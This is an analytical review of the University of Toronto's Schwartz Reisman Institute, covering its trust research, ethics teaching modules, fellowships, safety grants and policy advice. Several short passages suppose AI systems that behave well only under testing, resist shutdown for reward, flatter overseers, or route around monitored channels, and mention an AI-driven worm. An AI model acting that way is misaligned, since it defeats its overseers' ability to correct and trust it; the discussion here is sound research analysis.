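The ten did not agree on whether anyone can trust a machine. Rachel Katz, who studies chatbots that offer psychotherapy without a clinician, told the Schwartz Reisman Institute she believes it is impossible. Leo Huang, a psychologist, wanted to find out how people could have useful relationships with AI agents. Such a disagreement can be partly about what "trust" means. Philosophers often distinguish it from reliance. People rely on an alarm clock, but when it fails to ring they feel let down rather than betrayed, because a clock has no obligations to them. On this view, someone who "trusts" a chatbot either relies on it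 or trusts the company that runs it.

The white paper maps how different disciplines understand trust and combines their views into a framework. It sets out six principles that shape how trust grows, lasts and breaks, and argues that reliable performance isn't enough for trust. The larger group likewise treats trust as a relationship that people and institutions keep renegotiating, rather than a property of the software.

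This argument is persuasive for AI in public services. Suppose a computer program decides 98 per cent of benefits claims correctly, and the clerks it replaced got 95 per cent right. A claimant who is wrongly assessed and can't reach anybody to correct the mistake has good reason to distrust the benefits office, even though the program makes fewer mistakes than the clerks did. Improving the program to 99 per cent would halve the number of such claimants but wouldn't help the rest.

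The Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary of the paper does not mention loss of control or deception by AI systems, but the claim about performance is even more important in those cases. A model that behaves well only in tests could have a perfect record, so an overseer would need other evidence, such as an inspection of the model's inner workings. Atrisha Sarkar, a computer scientist in the original group who works on computational methods for AI safety, could have made this connection.

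### How the ethics modules work

McIlraith took the idea of teaching ethics inside computer science courses to Hadfield soon after the institute opened, according to the University of Toronto's *Pilot program embeds ethics into U of T undergraduate CS courses*. Harvard already had such a programme. The institute's *Ethics from the bottom up* reports that McIlraith and Diane Horton, another computer scientist, led a pilot for the institute and the computer science department. Their first team also included Maryam Majedi from computer science and Benjamin Wald and Emma McClure from philosophy. The Embedded Ethics Education Initiative, which McIlraith and Horton now lead with David Liu and Steven Coyne, reaches thousands of undergraduates a year.

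Each module pairs a technical idea from the course with an ethical one, so the work needs both computer scientists and philosophers. A computer scientist knows which design choices students can understand by week eight, and a philosopher can tell whether one of those choices raises a moral conflict or only a public relations problem. The initiative also planned a teaching fellowship for the philosophy graduate students who help teach the modules, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Eight research leads drive SRI's mission forward with new projects*.

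The module on contact tracing is an example. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a phone app could warn people who had been near an infected person. An app that sends every encounter to a central server helps health officials trace an outbreak, but it also gives the government a record of who met whom. An app that keeps the list on the phone protects privacy but gives officials less information. Students learning to organise data can see that choosing where to store it also means choosing between privacy and public health.

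Students prepared before class and did a short piece of writing worth 1 per cent of their grade, according to Somerset, in *Notes on: ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*. In class, they had to argue for a stakeholder the instructors assigned, such as a health professional or someone who puts privacy above everything else. This let them speak freely without revealing their own opinions. One of the team's principles was to "teach students how, not what to think".

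The University of Toronto's *Modules* offers eight modules that other universities may adapt, each taking two hours of class time. Besides contact tracing, they cover:

- addiction in game design
- language programs that seem human
- bias in image recognition
- software for people with disabilities
- the allocation of scarce resources
- the ethics of data visualisation
- the objectives of recommender systems

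None of these has alignment or catastrophic risk as its stated subject, although the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *About Us* page lists AI safety among the concerns behind the programme.

The module on recommender systems comes closest to AI alignment. If a video site gives its software one point per minute watched, three hours of clips that a user later regrets watching earn 180 points, and a ten-minute lesson that answers her question earns 10, so the software learns to offer the clips. The boat-racing system that circled for points had the same kind of alignment problem, and an instructor could go from there to systems that resist correction. A course on reinforcement learning could also have students write a reward for a delivery robot, then work out whether the robot would earn more by stopping its operator from switching it off.

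### What the evaluations found

Horton, McIlraith and colleagues tested the contact-tracing modules in winter 2021 and published the results in 2022. According to Somerset, 842 students took part. Of these, 217 were in a course with two ethics modules, and the rest were in a comparable course without any. Before and after, the students answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues in technology and their confidence in dealing with them. The maximum score was 42.

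| | With modules | Without modules |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score before | 28.14 | 27.87 |
| Mean score after | 32.39 | 28.21 |
| Change | +4.25 | +0.34 |
| Share of women | 24% | 38% |
| Share who were first in their family to enter higher education | 6% | 15% |

The final difference between the courses is statistically significant (p < 0.001) and fairly large, at about 0.6 standard deviations. The starting scores were almost equal, so greater initial interest among the students with modules does not explain it. But the researchers did not assign students to the courses at random, and the two groups differed in other ways, as the last rows show. Students also reported the scores themselves. After two classes on ethics, they know what answer their teachers hope for, and they may feel more confident about spotting a problem without being any better at it.

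Two later evaluations in the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* examined repeated exposure to ethics modules and the modules' effects in the workplace. In 2023, Horton and colleagues compared students who had encountered modules in different numbers of courses. They concluded that more modules are not necessarily better, and that a few spread over a degree may be enough to keep students interested and confident. If so, the best reason to add another module is to cover a new subject, and alignment is an obvious candidate.

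Their 2024 paper suggested that students may go on to learn about ethics by themselves, recognise ethical issues in their work placements, and find the modules helpful there. Horton made a stronger claim to the University of Toronto, saying "we have evidence" that students are better able to identify such issues at work. In the paper, they call for further assessment. A more convincing study would give students a realistic design with a hidden problem some months after the module and count how many notice it without a prompt.

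### The fellowships

The Schwartz Reisman Institute says that by 2024 it had awarded fellowships worth more than $1 million to over 100 of the university's scholars, an average of roughly $10,000 each. For 2026–27 it chose 15 graduate fellows, who each receive $7,500 for the year. The table groups the first faculty fellows, from 2020, and all the 2024 fellows by field.

| Field | 2020 (4 faculty members) | 2024 (4 faculty members, 15 graduate students) |
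|---|---|---|
| Computer science and engineering | 2: private data analysis; voting on public budgets | 7, including bias in medical imaging, robots that help older people, and tools for judging when to rely on AI |
| Social sciences, information and management | 0 | 8, including the effect of industrial robots on well-being in 67 countries, and software for homeless services |
| Health and environmental sciences | 0 | 3, including safeguards for AI in health care |
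| Humanities | 2: pollution data and colonialism; how people can learn from machines | 1: what makes an AI system trustworthy |

None of these 23 projects is mainly about catastrophic risk. The institute announced the 2024 cohort and the appointments of Duvenaud and Grosse at about the same time, so the two new chairs probably had little influence on the cohort. Manuela Collis, a management student, came closest to Duvenaud's later argument about gradual disempowerment. She asked which human abilities are so valuable that nobody should automate them, whereas most researchers ask which jobs machines could take. Her answer would help anyone who wants to limit automation before people lose their influence.

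One fellowship in the 2020 cohort led to the kind of co-authorship between scientists and other scholars that the gift agreement rewards. Aleksandar Nikolov, a computer scientist, worked on differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing statistics without exposing the people in the data. Let *D* and *D′* be two data sets that differ in one person's record. A randomised algorithm *M* satisfies the standard with parameter ε if, for every set *S* of possible results,

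Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

Suppose ε is 0.1 and, without a woman's record in the data, there is a 10 per cent chance that a published health statistic would lead an insurer to raise her premium. Adding her record can raise that chance to at most e^0.1 × 10 per cent, or about 11 per cent. The statistic may still harm her by revealing something about people like her, but taking part adds little to her risk.

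Most privacy law depends instead on whether anyone could identify her from what an organisation publishes. Nikolov and Nicolas Papernot proposed that regulation should focus on the properties of the algorithm rather than the anonymity of the data, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Inaugural SRI Faculty Fellows build bridges between disciplines*. With David Lie and the legal scholar Lisa Austin, they developed this proposal into an article for a 2021 conference of privacy lawyers. They also met a member of Parliament and explained what they thought was wrong with Bill C-11, a federal privacy bill. These are good results for a small fellowship, and they all concern privacy.

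The 2025–26 graduate fellows combined more distant subjects at a workshop that included operational safety, worker-led governance and democratic principles, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute. Operational safety can mean just keeping a deployed system reliable, so the workshop may not have covered catastrophic risk.

### A shared grant on human flourishing

The 2020 cohort also included Karina Vold, who used some of her fellowship to apply for a larger grant. She now leads the US$3.6 million flourishing project with the computer scientist Ashton Anderson and with Louis Tay. The Templeton Foundation funds the project, called Florea AI, according to the institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing*. The same amount would cover stipends for more than 30 cohorts of the institute's graduate fellows, at $112,500 a year.

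The project combines computer science, philosophy and psychology, and its starting point is that many people now ask chatbots for advice about their lives. The team wants to design conversational agents that are good for their users, and to find ways to measure how the agents affect them. Its members hope the agents will encourage long-term virtues such as patience, generosity and self-control.

Developers often train a model to give the answers that users prefer at the time. Somebody who has quarrelled with her sister may rate a chatbot highly for taking her side, and three months later regret following its advice. A chatbot that asked how the sister saw the quarrel might be rated lower that day but help her more. A computer scientist can train a model to behave either way, but if alignment means acting as people would want, the developer has to make a philosophical choice between what the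 user wants today and what she will want in three months.

The team held a workshop on the subject in Toronto in July 2026. Participants discussed an ICML 2026 position paper, *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, which proposes a mode that users can switch on. Developers would judge it by longer-term results, such as steady progress, less regret, and whether the model disagrees with users when it should.

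Florea AI is a better example of shared work than any of the discussion groups, because a philosopher and a computer scientist share responsibility for its funding and results. It combines alignment with AI ethics, since dependence on chatbots and manipulation by them are harms of AI in use. It does not address catastrophic risk, although Vold has written about existential risk elsewhere. Its work may still be relevant to catastrophic risk, because a model that learns to please its users could also learn to tell its supervisors what they want to hear.

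The obvious worry about the project is paternalism, because the designers have to decide what a good life includes. Letting users choose the mode addresses much of this worry but makes the benefits harder to measure. People who switch it on probably already want to change, so they might do better than other users even if the mode had no effect. The team would need to give the mode to some volunteers at random and compare them with the rest.

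## Safety grants, the Vector Institute and advice to the Canadian government

A private foundation pays for the flourishing project. The Canadian government has paid for several of the institute's AI safety projects and asks some of the institute's members for advice. Several of these members also have posts at the Vector Institute, so their work isn't solely the Schwartz Reisman Institute's.

### The Vector Institute

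The Vector Institute, a machine-learning research centre co-founded by Hinton, opened in Toronto in 2017. The University of Toronto describes it as a partnership between government, universities and industry, with Hinton as chief scientific adviser. Ontario, the federal government and industry sponsors fund it. Vector supports research, trains specialists and helps companies and hospitals adopt AI, and its stated aims include economic growth. In June 2023 Ontario promised it up to $27 million more, partly to make businesses more competitive. Vector therefore works largely to increase the use of AI, while the Schwartz Reisman Institute studies how AI affects people and what rules it needs.

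At least four people have had posts at both.

| Person | Vector Institute | Schwartz Reisman Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Chief scientific adviser | Advisory Board member and strategic adviser |
| Sheila McIlraith | Canada CIFAR AI chair | Associate director and research lead |
| Nicolas Papernot | Faculty member and Canada CIFAR AI chair | Faculty affiliate |
| Gillian Hadfield | Canada CIFAR AI chair | First director, now a faculty affiliate |

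The chairs in the table belong to a national scheme that McIlraith credits with attracting "a critical mass of exceptional AI researchers" (CIFAR, 2023). The federal government's 2026 AI strategy pays for about 70 more research positions under the scheme (Swensrude, 2026, *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*).

The Schwartz Reisman Institute and the Vector Institute have worked together on a few projects. They run the AI safety discussion group with the computer science department, and they collaborated on Hinton's 2023 lecture. In 2021 they were also working on open-source tools to make AI systems safer and more secure. These projects are better evidence of collaboration than McIlraith's shared appointment, because she could write a paper that both institutes list among their achievements even if nobody at either had discussed it with the other.

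The Vector Institute and Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Response to Consultation on Ontario’s Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* (2021) advised Ontario on rules for the provincial government's own use of AI. Hadfield signed it with Garth Gibson, Vector's president. They advised the province not to begin by defining AI, because New York City had tried to regulate automated decisions and got stuck on the definition. They recommended that Ontario instead try out its rules on a few high-stakes decisions, for example in policing or health, and regularly audit the systems it was already using. An audit of AI in schools, they suggested, should cover graduation rates and mental health as well as test scores, and look for differences by gender, race and language. They also wanted private firms to certify AI systems, an idea close to Hadfield's regulatory markets.

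All of this concerns present harms. Auditing a system after its release makes sense for a program that marks essays, because the school can correct the marks, but it is much less useful for a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible. Ontario has since passed a law requiring accountability frameworks for AI in the public sector. The law fits the letter's general aims, but many others could respond to the same public consultation, so it is unclear how much the letter influenced the law.

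### David Lie's $5.6 million project

Lie and 18 other researchers received $5.6 million over four years for "An End-to-End Approach to Safe and Secure AI Systems". The money comes from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, which funds university science, and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The two formed a partnership in August 2023 to support research on four topics that matter to CSE and the government, and Lie's project was the first. In the University of Toronto Department of Computer Science's *SRI Director David Lie and CS collaborators awarded $5.6 million*, Lie said CSE doesn't traditionally give much money to academic research.

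The researchers come from the University of Toronto, Concordia, Waterloo and York. Five of Lie's collaborators belong to the Schwartz Reisman Institute: McIlraith, Papernot, Nisarg Shah, Marsha Chechik and Igor Gilitschenski. They plan to study the whole process of making and using an AI system:

- **Data.** They want to check that nobody has tampered with the data, clean it, and find ways to train models where reliable data is scarce.
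- **Training.** The training method should protect the privacy of the people in the data.
- **The finished model.** It should be fair, interpretable and robust, which means that it keeps working when somebody feeds it misleading inputs. The team also plans to use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification.
- **Use.** The team will work on auditing and write guidelines to help users of AI comply with regulations.

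These stages are worth studying together because a safeguard at one stage can do damage at another. Suppose a hospital counts patients by condition before training a model, and adds random noise to each count to protect their privacy. If the noise is typically about 10, a count of 9,800 patients with a common condition changes by about 0.1 per cent, while a count of 200 patients with a rare condition changes by about 5 per cent. The model will learn less about the rare condition, and if that condition mostly affects one ethnic group, the privacy safeguard has made the model less fair. The 2021 letter to Ontario had already mentioned such trade-offs between fairness, quality and privacy. The team is well placed to measure them because it includes Papernot, who works on privacy, and Shah, who works on fairness.

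Legal compliance looks less well covered. All 13 collaborators the department names are computer scientists, though Lie has written with lawyers before. Guidelines on regulation would need someone who can say what a regulator would accept as proof of fairness, which a formula can't determine.

The department connected the grant with the 2024 paper in *Science* by Hinton and others, including its estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety. But the project is about safety in Lie's broad sense, and none of its stated aims concerns extinction or loss of control. Some of its methods could still help catastrophic-risk researchers. Interpretability might help expose a model that deceives its overseers, and checks on training data might stop somebody from planting hidden behaviour in a model. The department's announcement came at the start of the funding, when the project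 had plans but no publications.

### Sheila McIlraith's rules for AI agents

McIlraith's own grant is far smaller, at $100,000 for one year, but closer to the institute's original interest in norms. It was one of ten that CIFAR announced in June 2025 (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). She and two postdoctoral researchers, Toryn Klassen and Silviu Pitis, set out to let organisations that deploy AI agents add their own constraints on what the agents do, which can come from industry rules, local laws or social norms. The Schwartz Reisman Institute says the project is aimed especially at small and medium-sized businesses, which often lack the tools and expertise to prevent unsafe behaviour.

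The project calls these constraints Desired Behavior Specifications, which are formal enough for software to apply and plain enough for people to read. One aim is to build a system that can extract such rules from a company's training manual.

In a hypothetical example, a company in Ottawa with 40 employees buys an AI agent, made in California, to advertise jobs, read applications and check references. Ontario law requires employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring. Employers also customarily ask applicants before contacting their current boss, who may not know they want to leave. The agent's developer may not have thought of either rule, but both are in the manual the company gives to new staff.

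The software turns the custom into a rule with two states for each applicant. She begins in "no consent", and the software blocks any message from the agent to her current employer. If she ticks a box on the form, she moves to "consent given" and the agent may write to them. If she changes her mind, she returns to "no consent". For the disclosure rule, the software only has to check that every advertisement includes the notice. A manager can read and correct both rules, which wouldn't be possible if they existed only as patterns in the model's weights.

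The company could also put the rule into the agent's reward, but the penalty for breaking it would have to be large enough. Suppose the agent earns 5 points for each day it saves in filling a post, and writing to the boss without permission saves three days. With a penalty of 10 points, the agent still gains 5 by breaking the rule. The penalty would have to be more than 15 points, or the software would have to block the action. Hadfield's robot had the same problem with the vase. Hadfield wants the machine to predict the norm, whereas McIlraith's approach lets the deployer supply it and is easier to build and check.

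The manual also brings back the problem of incomplete contracts, because it leaves out whatever its author thought was obvious. If a rule blocks only email, the agent may telephone. The rules also affect people who didn't write them. The company might tell the agent to reject applicants with a career gap of more than a year, which would exclude many mothers. Discrimination law therefore needs to override a deployer's rules, and applicants need some way to complain. Su's or Shah's work on rights and fairness would help more here than better software.

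For catastrophic risk, much depends on whether the agent can act only through channels that the software monitors. An agent that can only send messages and post advertisements is easy to confine, but one that can write and run its own programs might reach the boss, or another company's computers, by a route that no rule covers. Deployers' rules are a sensible defence against ordinary accidents and unfairness, but a limited one against an agent trying to get round them. The accounts by Brooks and the institute describe the project's aims but report no results.

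### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

McIlraith's grant came from a research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the federal government launched in Montréal on 12 November 2024 (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). The institute is part of the federal innovation department and has an initial budget of $50 million over five years. It studies the risks of the most advanced AI systems and develops tools to reduce them. CIFAR runs one of its two research streams, in which researchers propose their own projects, and the National Research Council runs the other, in which the government chooses the subjects. That second stream had begun 13 projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection and autonomous agents, according to *Question Period Note* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2025).

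Before the Canadian institute launched, people disagreed about what it should do. In *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI*, Cass-Beggs (2024) called for a highly focused agenda on severe threats to public safety, including AI that acts in ways people can't control, and for a second body inside the government to turn the research into policy. The Schwartz Reisman Institute compared the Canadian plans with similar institutes in Britain, the United States and the European Union, and asked what scope, expertise and authority the new institute would need. When the new institute opened, the government still hadn't decided which risks to test models for, or whether to test them before release, according to The Logic.

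CIFAR says its programme is meant to address both short- and long-term risks of frontier AI, and its first 16 projects cover both.

| Type of project | Number | Funding | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst grants, June 2025 | 10 | $100,000 each | Misinformation; private data in image generators; guardrails for AI agents; safety in automated chemistry laboratories |
| Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 | Not in the announcements cited here | Fake evidence in courts; bias against dialects |
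| Alignment projects | 4 | $165,000 each | Alignment methods from game theory, statistics and physics |

According to CIFAR, the alignment projects are part of an international effort led by the UK AI Security Institute. Together with the catalyst grants, they cost $1.66 million in their first year. Lie's project alone is worth more than three times that. Most of the 16 projects deal either with advanced systems that might misbehave or with harms such as bias and misinformation. Nationally, these two kinds of work look much like parallel programmes under one host.

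A later round of funding gave researchers in the social sciences and humanities more of an opening. In October 2025 CIFAR invited them to lead projects on the social, ethical and governance side of AI safety, in *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025). A sociologist of work could have used such a grant to study, with a computer scientist, whether the staff who supervise AI agents have the time and authority to stop them. The answer would matter both for the staff and for control of the agents.

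Members of the Schwartz Reisman Institute have been involved in the programme from the beginning. Papernot directs it with the legal scholar Catherine Régis, and it has $27 million in federal funding, according to The Logic. McIlraith and Hadfield received catalyst grants. Hadfield's funds research that uses debates between AI agents to test and improve their reasoning about norms. Papernot also works with McIlraith on Lie's project. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a country with few AI safety researchers, but they make independent review of applications more important.

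Papernot's own research shows why testing models matters for security. In June 2026 his laboratory demonstrated that free models could drive a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads and steals computing power from the machines it takes over. The team published the result after careful review to give defenders a head start, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*. Papernot thinks basic precautions such as stronger authentication would do more good than waiting for a clever AI defence. He spoke about the subject at a Schwartz Reisman Institute event that September.

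The national strategy of June 2026 gave the safety institute $50 million to expand, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) said the institute would conduct transparent evaluations of AI models. In July it signed an agreement with its South Korean counterpart, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). In October Britain and Canada renewed their partnership, with plans to share information about frontier risks, coordinate evaluations and perhaps exchange staff.

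Canada's diplomacy had also begun to address catastrophic risk. Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in November the government joined other countries and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere in a declaration on AI safety and security. Signing declarations is easy, however, so the evaluations will be a better test of the government's intentions, especially if they find something that a company would rather not publish.

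### Advice to Ottawa

The Schwartz Reisman Institute has advised the federal government through articles, policy briefs, formal submissions and seats on advisory bodies. The table classifies the main examples.

| Advice | Kind of risk | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Mostly present harms | The bill failed, and separate bills on privacy and online safety followed |
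| Lie's and Duvenaud's seats on an advisory group | Both, judging by their research | It expanded the safety institute, but their influence is unclear |
| Article on AI companions | Present harms | It proposed duties for chatbots in Bill C-34 and new privacy rules in Bill C-36 |
| Brief on therapy chatbots | Present harms | Bill C-34 covers chatbots, but the provinces regulate therapists |
| Submission on transparency | The consultation's subjects bear on both | It had made no commitment when it opened the consultation |

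The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was Canada's first attempt at a comprehensive AI law. The government introduced it in 2022 as part of Bill C-27, and it mainly addressed harm to individuals and biased decisions. It stalled in January 2025. The next month, Maggie Arai, who works on policy at the institute, argued in *What’s Next After AIDA?* (2025) that AI governance in Canada had not stalled with it. Ontario's laws on AI in hiring and the public sector support her argument. The federal government has since divided the subject among several bills. By mid-2026, Parliament had passed one against sexual deepfakes and another against AI misinformation in elections, and was still considering the larger bills on privacy and online safety.

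Hadfield had served on the government's first Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence. On 6 March 2025, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the government appointed Lie and Duvenaud to a new Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, which advises it and the safety institute on risks. Together they could cover both present harms and catastrophic risk. The Schwartz Reisman Institute welcomed the appointments at a time when, in its view, the United States and Britain were turning away from their earlier safety agendas. Both men probably wanted the later expansion of the safety institute, but Bengio, Hinton and allied governments had publicly called for similar measures, and outsiders seldom learn whose advice led to a government decision.

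#### Companions and therapists

The institute's policy staff have written most about harms that people already experience. *AI companions*, by Demanuele and Arai, compares companion chatbots to social media, which governments regulated only after the damage was widespread. Companions collect more intimate data because users confide in them. They also tend to agree with their users, and some try to keep users talking by claiming to be sad when left alone. Early reports suggested that active users spent an average of two hours a day on one service, Character.ai.

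Demanuele and Arai recommend reviving the government's lapsed bills on online harms and privacy and applying them to AI companies. They also suggest age restrictions and limits on children's use. They fear that AI companions will erode people's patience and ability to negotiate. This partly resembles Duvenaud's argument about culture in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but they don't extend it to a permanent loss of human influence.

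*Therapy bots*, a brief from the Schwartz Reisman Institute, starts from a gap in Canadian law that lets chatbots offer therapy without the qualifications a person would need. It cites a 2025 Stanford study in which two popular bots missed clear signs that a user was suicidal and simply answered the user's question. A psychiatrist who posed as a troubled teenager found bots that claimed to be licensed human therapists and urged him to cancel real appointments. The institute doesn't want a ban, because a clinical trial found that a chatbot trained on carefully selected data could help patients. Some of its researchers also found that language models may be better than people at writing stories that weaken someone's negative beliefs about themselves.

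The institute suggested that existing regulators of psychotherapy could oversee these products. This is sensible, since they already know how to recognize bad therapy. But they are provincial bodies that regulate people, so each province would probably have to change its law to cover chatbots. A company could also avoid the rules by calling its product a "wellness companion". A federal law on chatbots would close that gap better if its duties depended on how people use the product rather than on what the company calls it.

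The federal government's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would give chatbot and social media services duties to protect children, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*. Bill C-36 would strengthen privacy law. These bills match much of what Demanuele and Arai asked for, but others were asking too, and two events were stronger arguments for regulation than any brief. OpenAI's systems had flagged the conversations of a user who later killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, and the company closed the account without telling the police. People had also used xAI's chatbot Grok to make millions of sexualised images of women and children without their consent. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* cites both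 as reasons for immediate rules. The institute can fairly say that it identified the problem, but it would be much harder to show that its advice caused the bills.

#### The 2026 submission on transparency

In July 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) opened a consultation on making AI more transparent. It asked for views on five subjects: identifying AI-generated content, telling people when they are dealing with AI, information about how systems work, reports of serious incidents, and ways to track AI agents. The discussion paper describes risks such as fraud, biased decisions, job losses and environmental damage. It omits extinction and loss of control, even though half of surveyed Canadians consider AI a threat to humanity, according to Swensrude. But catastrophic-risk researchers also ask for incident reports and ways to track agents.

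The Schwartz Reisman Institute answered with nine recommendations, based on the work of 20 researchers in computer science, law, psychology, economics and philosophy. No other advice the institute gave Ottawa drew on such a wide range of people. The institute argued that the government should treat transparency as "information infrastructure". Both the phrase and the reasoning resemble Hadfield's normative infrastructure. A shared system of records lets regulators, researchers and customers compare many products, while a notice on one chatbot helps only the person using it.

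Other submissions were more specific about what companies should disclose. *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026) proposed a law that would make companies publish their safety policies, including their rules on when they pass a user's conversations to the police. It also called for companies to disclose the works in their training data and report each year on official demands for user data. Geist doubts that the bills already before Parliament will be enough, and expects Bill C-36 to do little for transparency in automated decisions until at least 2030. The consultation closed on 22 September. The government had said beforehand that it might decide no further action was necessary.

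If the government does set up a register of serious incidents, it will have to define "serious", and who finds the register useful will depend on that definition. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers would qualify under almost any definition. A benefits program that wrongly takes $50 from each of 4,000 people might not, because no single loss is large, although the losses total $200,000. If seriousness were measured only by the worst harm to any one person, the register would serve risk researchers well but miss much of what ethics researchers look for. The government could avoid this by also requiring a report whenever many small losses have the same cause.

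## Who publishes with whom

A published paper is better evidence of collaboration than a seminar because it shows who worked together and on what. The institute's donors recognised this when they asked for ten papers a year written jointly by a scientist and a scholar in the humanities or social sciences.

### The publication target

In its 2021 plan, the Schwartz Reisman Institute adopted two ways of counting publications. The donors' target covers only scholars affiliated with the institute, while the institute's own measure covers any professor, postdoctoral researcher or graduate student at the university who writes on its subjects. Two people with no connection to the institute could therefore raise its score. A paper with only one author can also count as interdisciplinary because of its method. The institute meant to use the lists of publications and grants that the university compiles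 for purposes such as world rankings. The baseline was 2018–19, before the institute opened.

The institute also planned to give its Council of Deans a progress report in fall 2021, so the deans and donors may know whether it met the target. Its public announcements about the 2025–28 plan and its members' papers in 2026 don't include this information.

The institute has probably met the target for the number of papers. According to the institute, its members had 24 papers and seven position papers at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, and 13 at FAccT, the conference on fairness and accountability. That is 44 in total, against a target of 50 for the whole year. Some of the ICML papers are on machine-learning theory and might not count as work on technology and society, but members also publish in journals and at many other conferences. Even the later target, if it does mean a rise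 of 35 per cent, would require only 67 or 68 papers a year from more than 180 researchers.

The ten mixed papers are harder to check. The announcements give totals and subjects, but not the authors' fields.

### Vold and Harris on existential risk

Karina Vold and Daniel Harris wrote *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*. It is an obvious candidate for joint scholarship, since Vold works on both subjects and the chapter explains catastrophic risk in a book for people interested in ethics. Vold and Harris ask what makes a risk existential, then examine three common reasons for thinking that AI poses one:

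- **The control problem.** People might be unable to control a system that is much more intelligent than they are and has goals that conflict with theirs.
- **An arms race.** Countries that compete to lead in AI could cause disruption around the world, for example by neglecting safety to get ahead.
- **Weapons.** AI could make weapons more destructive or easier to use.

An arms race or a new weapon could be catastrophic even if no machine ever had its own aims, so someone who finds Hinton's superintelligence far-fetched can still take these two arguments seriously.

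Ethics researchers can also approach the subject through weapons. If a drone chooses its own target and kills a farmer, they will ask who is responsible. A risk researcher will ask what happens when two armies of such drones react to each other faster than any general can intervene. The answers to both questions depend on how much of the decision a person still makes.

The chapter is about existential risk, not bias, privacy or labour. It brings risk research to readers interested in ethics but does not combine the two kinds of research.

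### McIlraith and Klassen on considerate agents

Sheila McIlraith and Toryn Klassen approach the subject through computer science. With Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and Rodrigo Toro Icarte, they published *Be Considerate* in 2022, on how to stop an AI agent from harming others as a side effect of doing its task. Hadfield's robot had this problem with the vase. Instead of listing everything the agent must not touch, the designers add to its reward an estimate of how well others will be able to pursue their own goals afterwards. In simplified form, the agent tries to maximise

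own reward + *w* × expected future reward of the others,

where *w* is the weight it gives to other people or agents.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for cooking a meal and leaving the kitchen dirty, or 9 if it also cleans up. The next cook can expect 4 points in a dirty kitchen and 8 in a clean one. The robot multiplies the next cook's expected points by *w* and adds them to its own. If *w* is 0, the robot leaves the mess. If *w* is 0.5, the dirty kitchen scores 10 + 2 = 12 and the clean one 9 + 4 = 13, so the robot cleans up. It cleans up whenever *w* is above 0.25.

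The method raises a question about fairness once several people use the kitchen. If the robot stores the pans on a high shelf, tall Ana can expect 7 points and short Ben 1. On a low shelf, they can expect 3.5 each. A robot that maximizes their total reward will choose the high shelf, for 8 points instead of 7, while one that looks after whoever is worst off will choose the low shelf. The designers have to decide which rule is right, and they can't settle that with mathematics.

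Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith published *Remembering to Be Fair* with Elliot Creager in 2024. They point out that the fairness of a decision often depends on earlier ones. Suppose a clinic has one appointment a day, and two patients, Ana and Ben, both ask for it every day. If the clinic's software uses only that day's requests, and Ana's need is always slightly greater, Ben will never see the doctor. If the software also keeps a record of past appointments, it can give Ben a turn. The clinic also has to decide when to check for fairness. One patient will be ahead after the first day, so the clinic can't treat them equally at every moment, but it can easily do so over every two days.

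The same three people have worked on both safety and fairness, but in separate papers and with other computer scientists as co-authors. Preventing side effects in simple simulations is also far from preventing extinction. The work would be more relevant to catastrophic risk if somebody tested whether a considerate agent lets people switch it off. A capable agent might estimate that people would be better off if it kept running, or change what they want so that its plans score well. An ethics researcher could contribute to the same study by asking whose future reward the agent counts and who may object to the estimate.

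### Ten publications compared

The table compares these three publications with seven others since 2019. All ten concern safety, norms, law or ethics, and have at least two authors, including somebody who has been the institute's director, a chair or a research lead. The selection was made by hand and favours works that might connect risk and ethics. A work counts as both risk and ethics if it discusses catastrophic risk and harms of AI in use, and as neither if it is mainly about something else, including alignment in general.

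| Publication | Author from the institute | Authors' fields | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Regulatory Markets*, both versions | Hadfield | Law, AI policy | Both |
| Article on privacy law, 2021 | Lie | Computer science, law | Ethics |
| Vold and Harris, 2021 | Vold | Philosophy | Risk |
| The berry experiment, 2022 | Hadfield | AI research, law | Neither |
| Evaluation of ethics modules, 2022 | McIlraith | Computer science, philosophy | Ethics |
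| *Be Considerate*, 2022 | McIlraith | Computer science | Neither |
| *Remembering to Be Fair*, 2024 | McIlraith | Computer science | Ethics |
| The paper in *Science*, 2024 | Hadfield, McIlraith | Mostly machine learning, some law and social science | Both, but mainly risk |
| *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025 | Duvenaud | Mostly AI research | Both |
| *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, 2026 | Hadfield | Law, computer science | Both |

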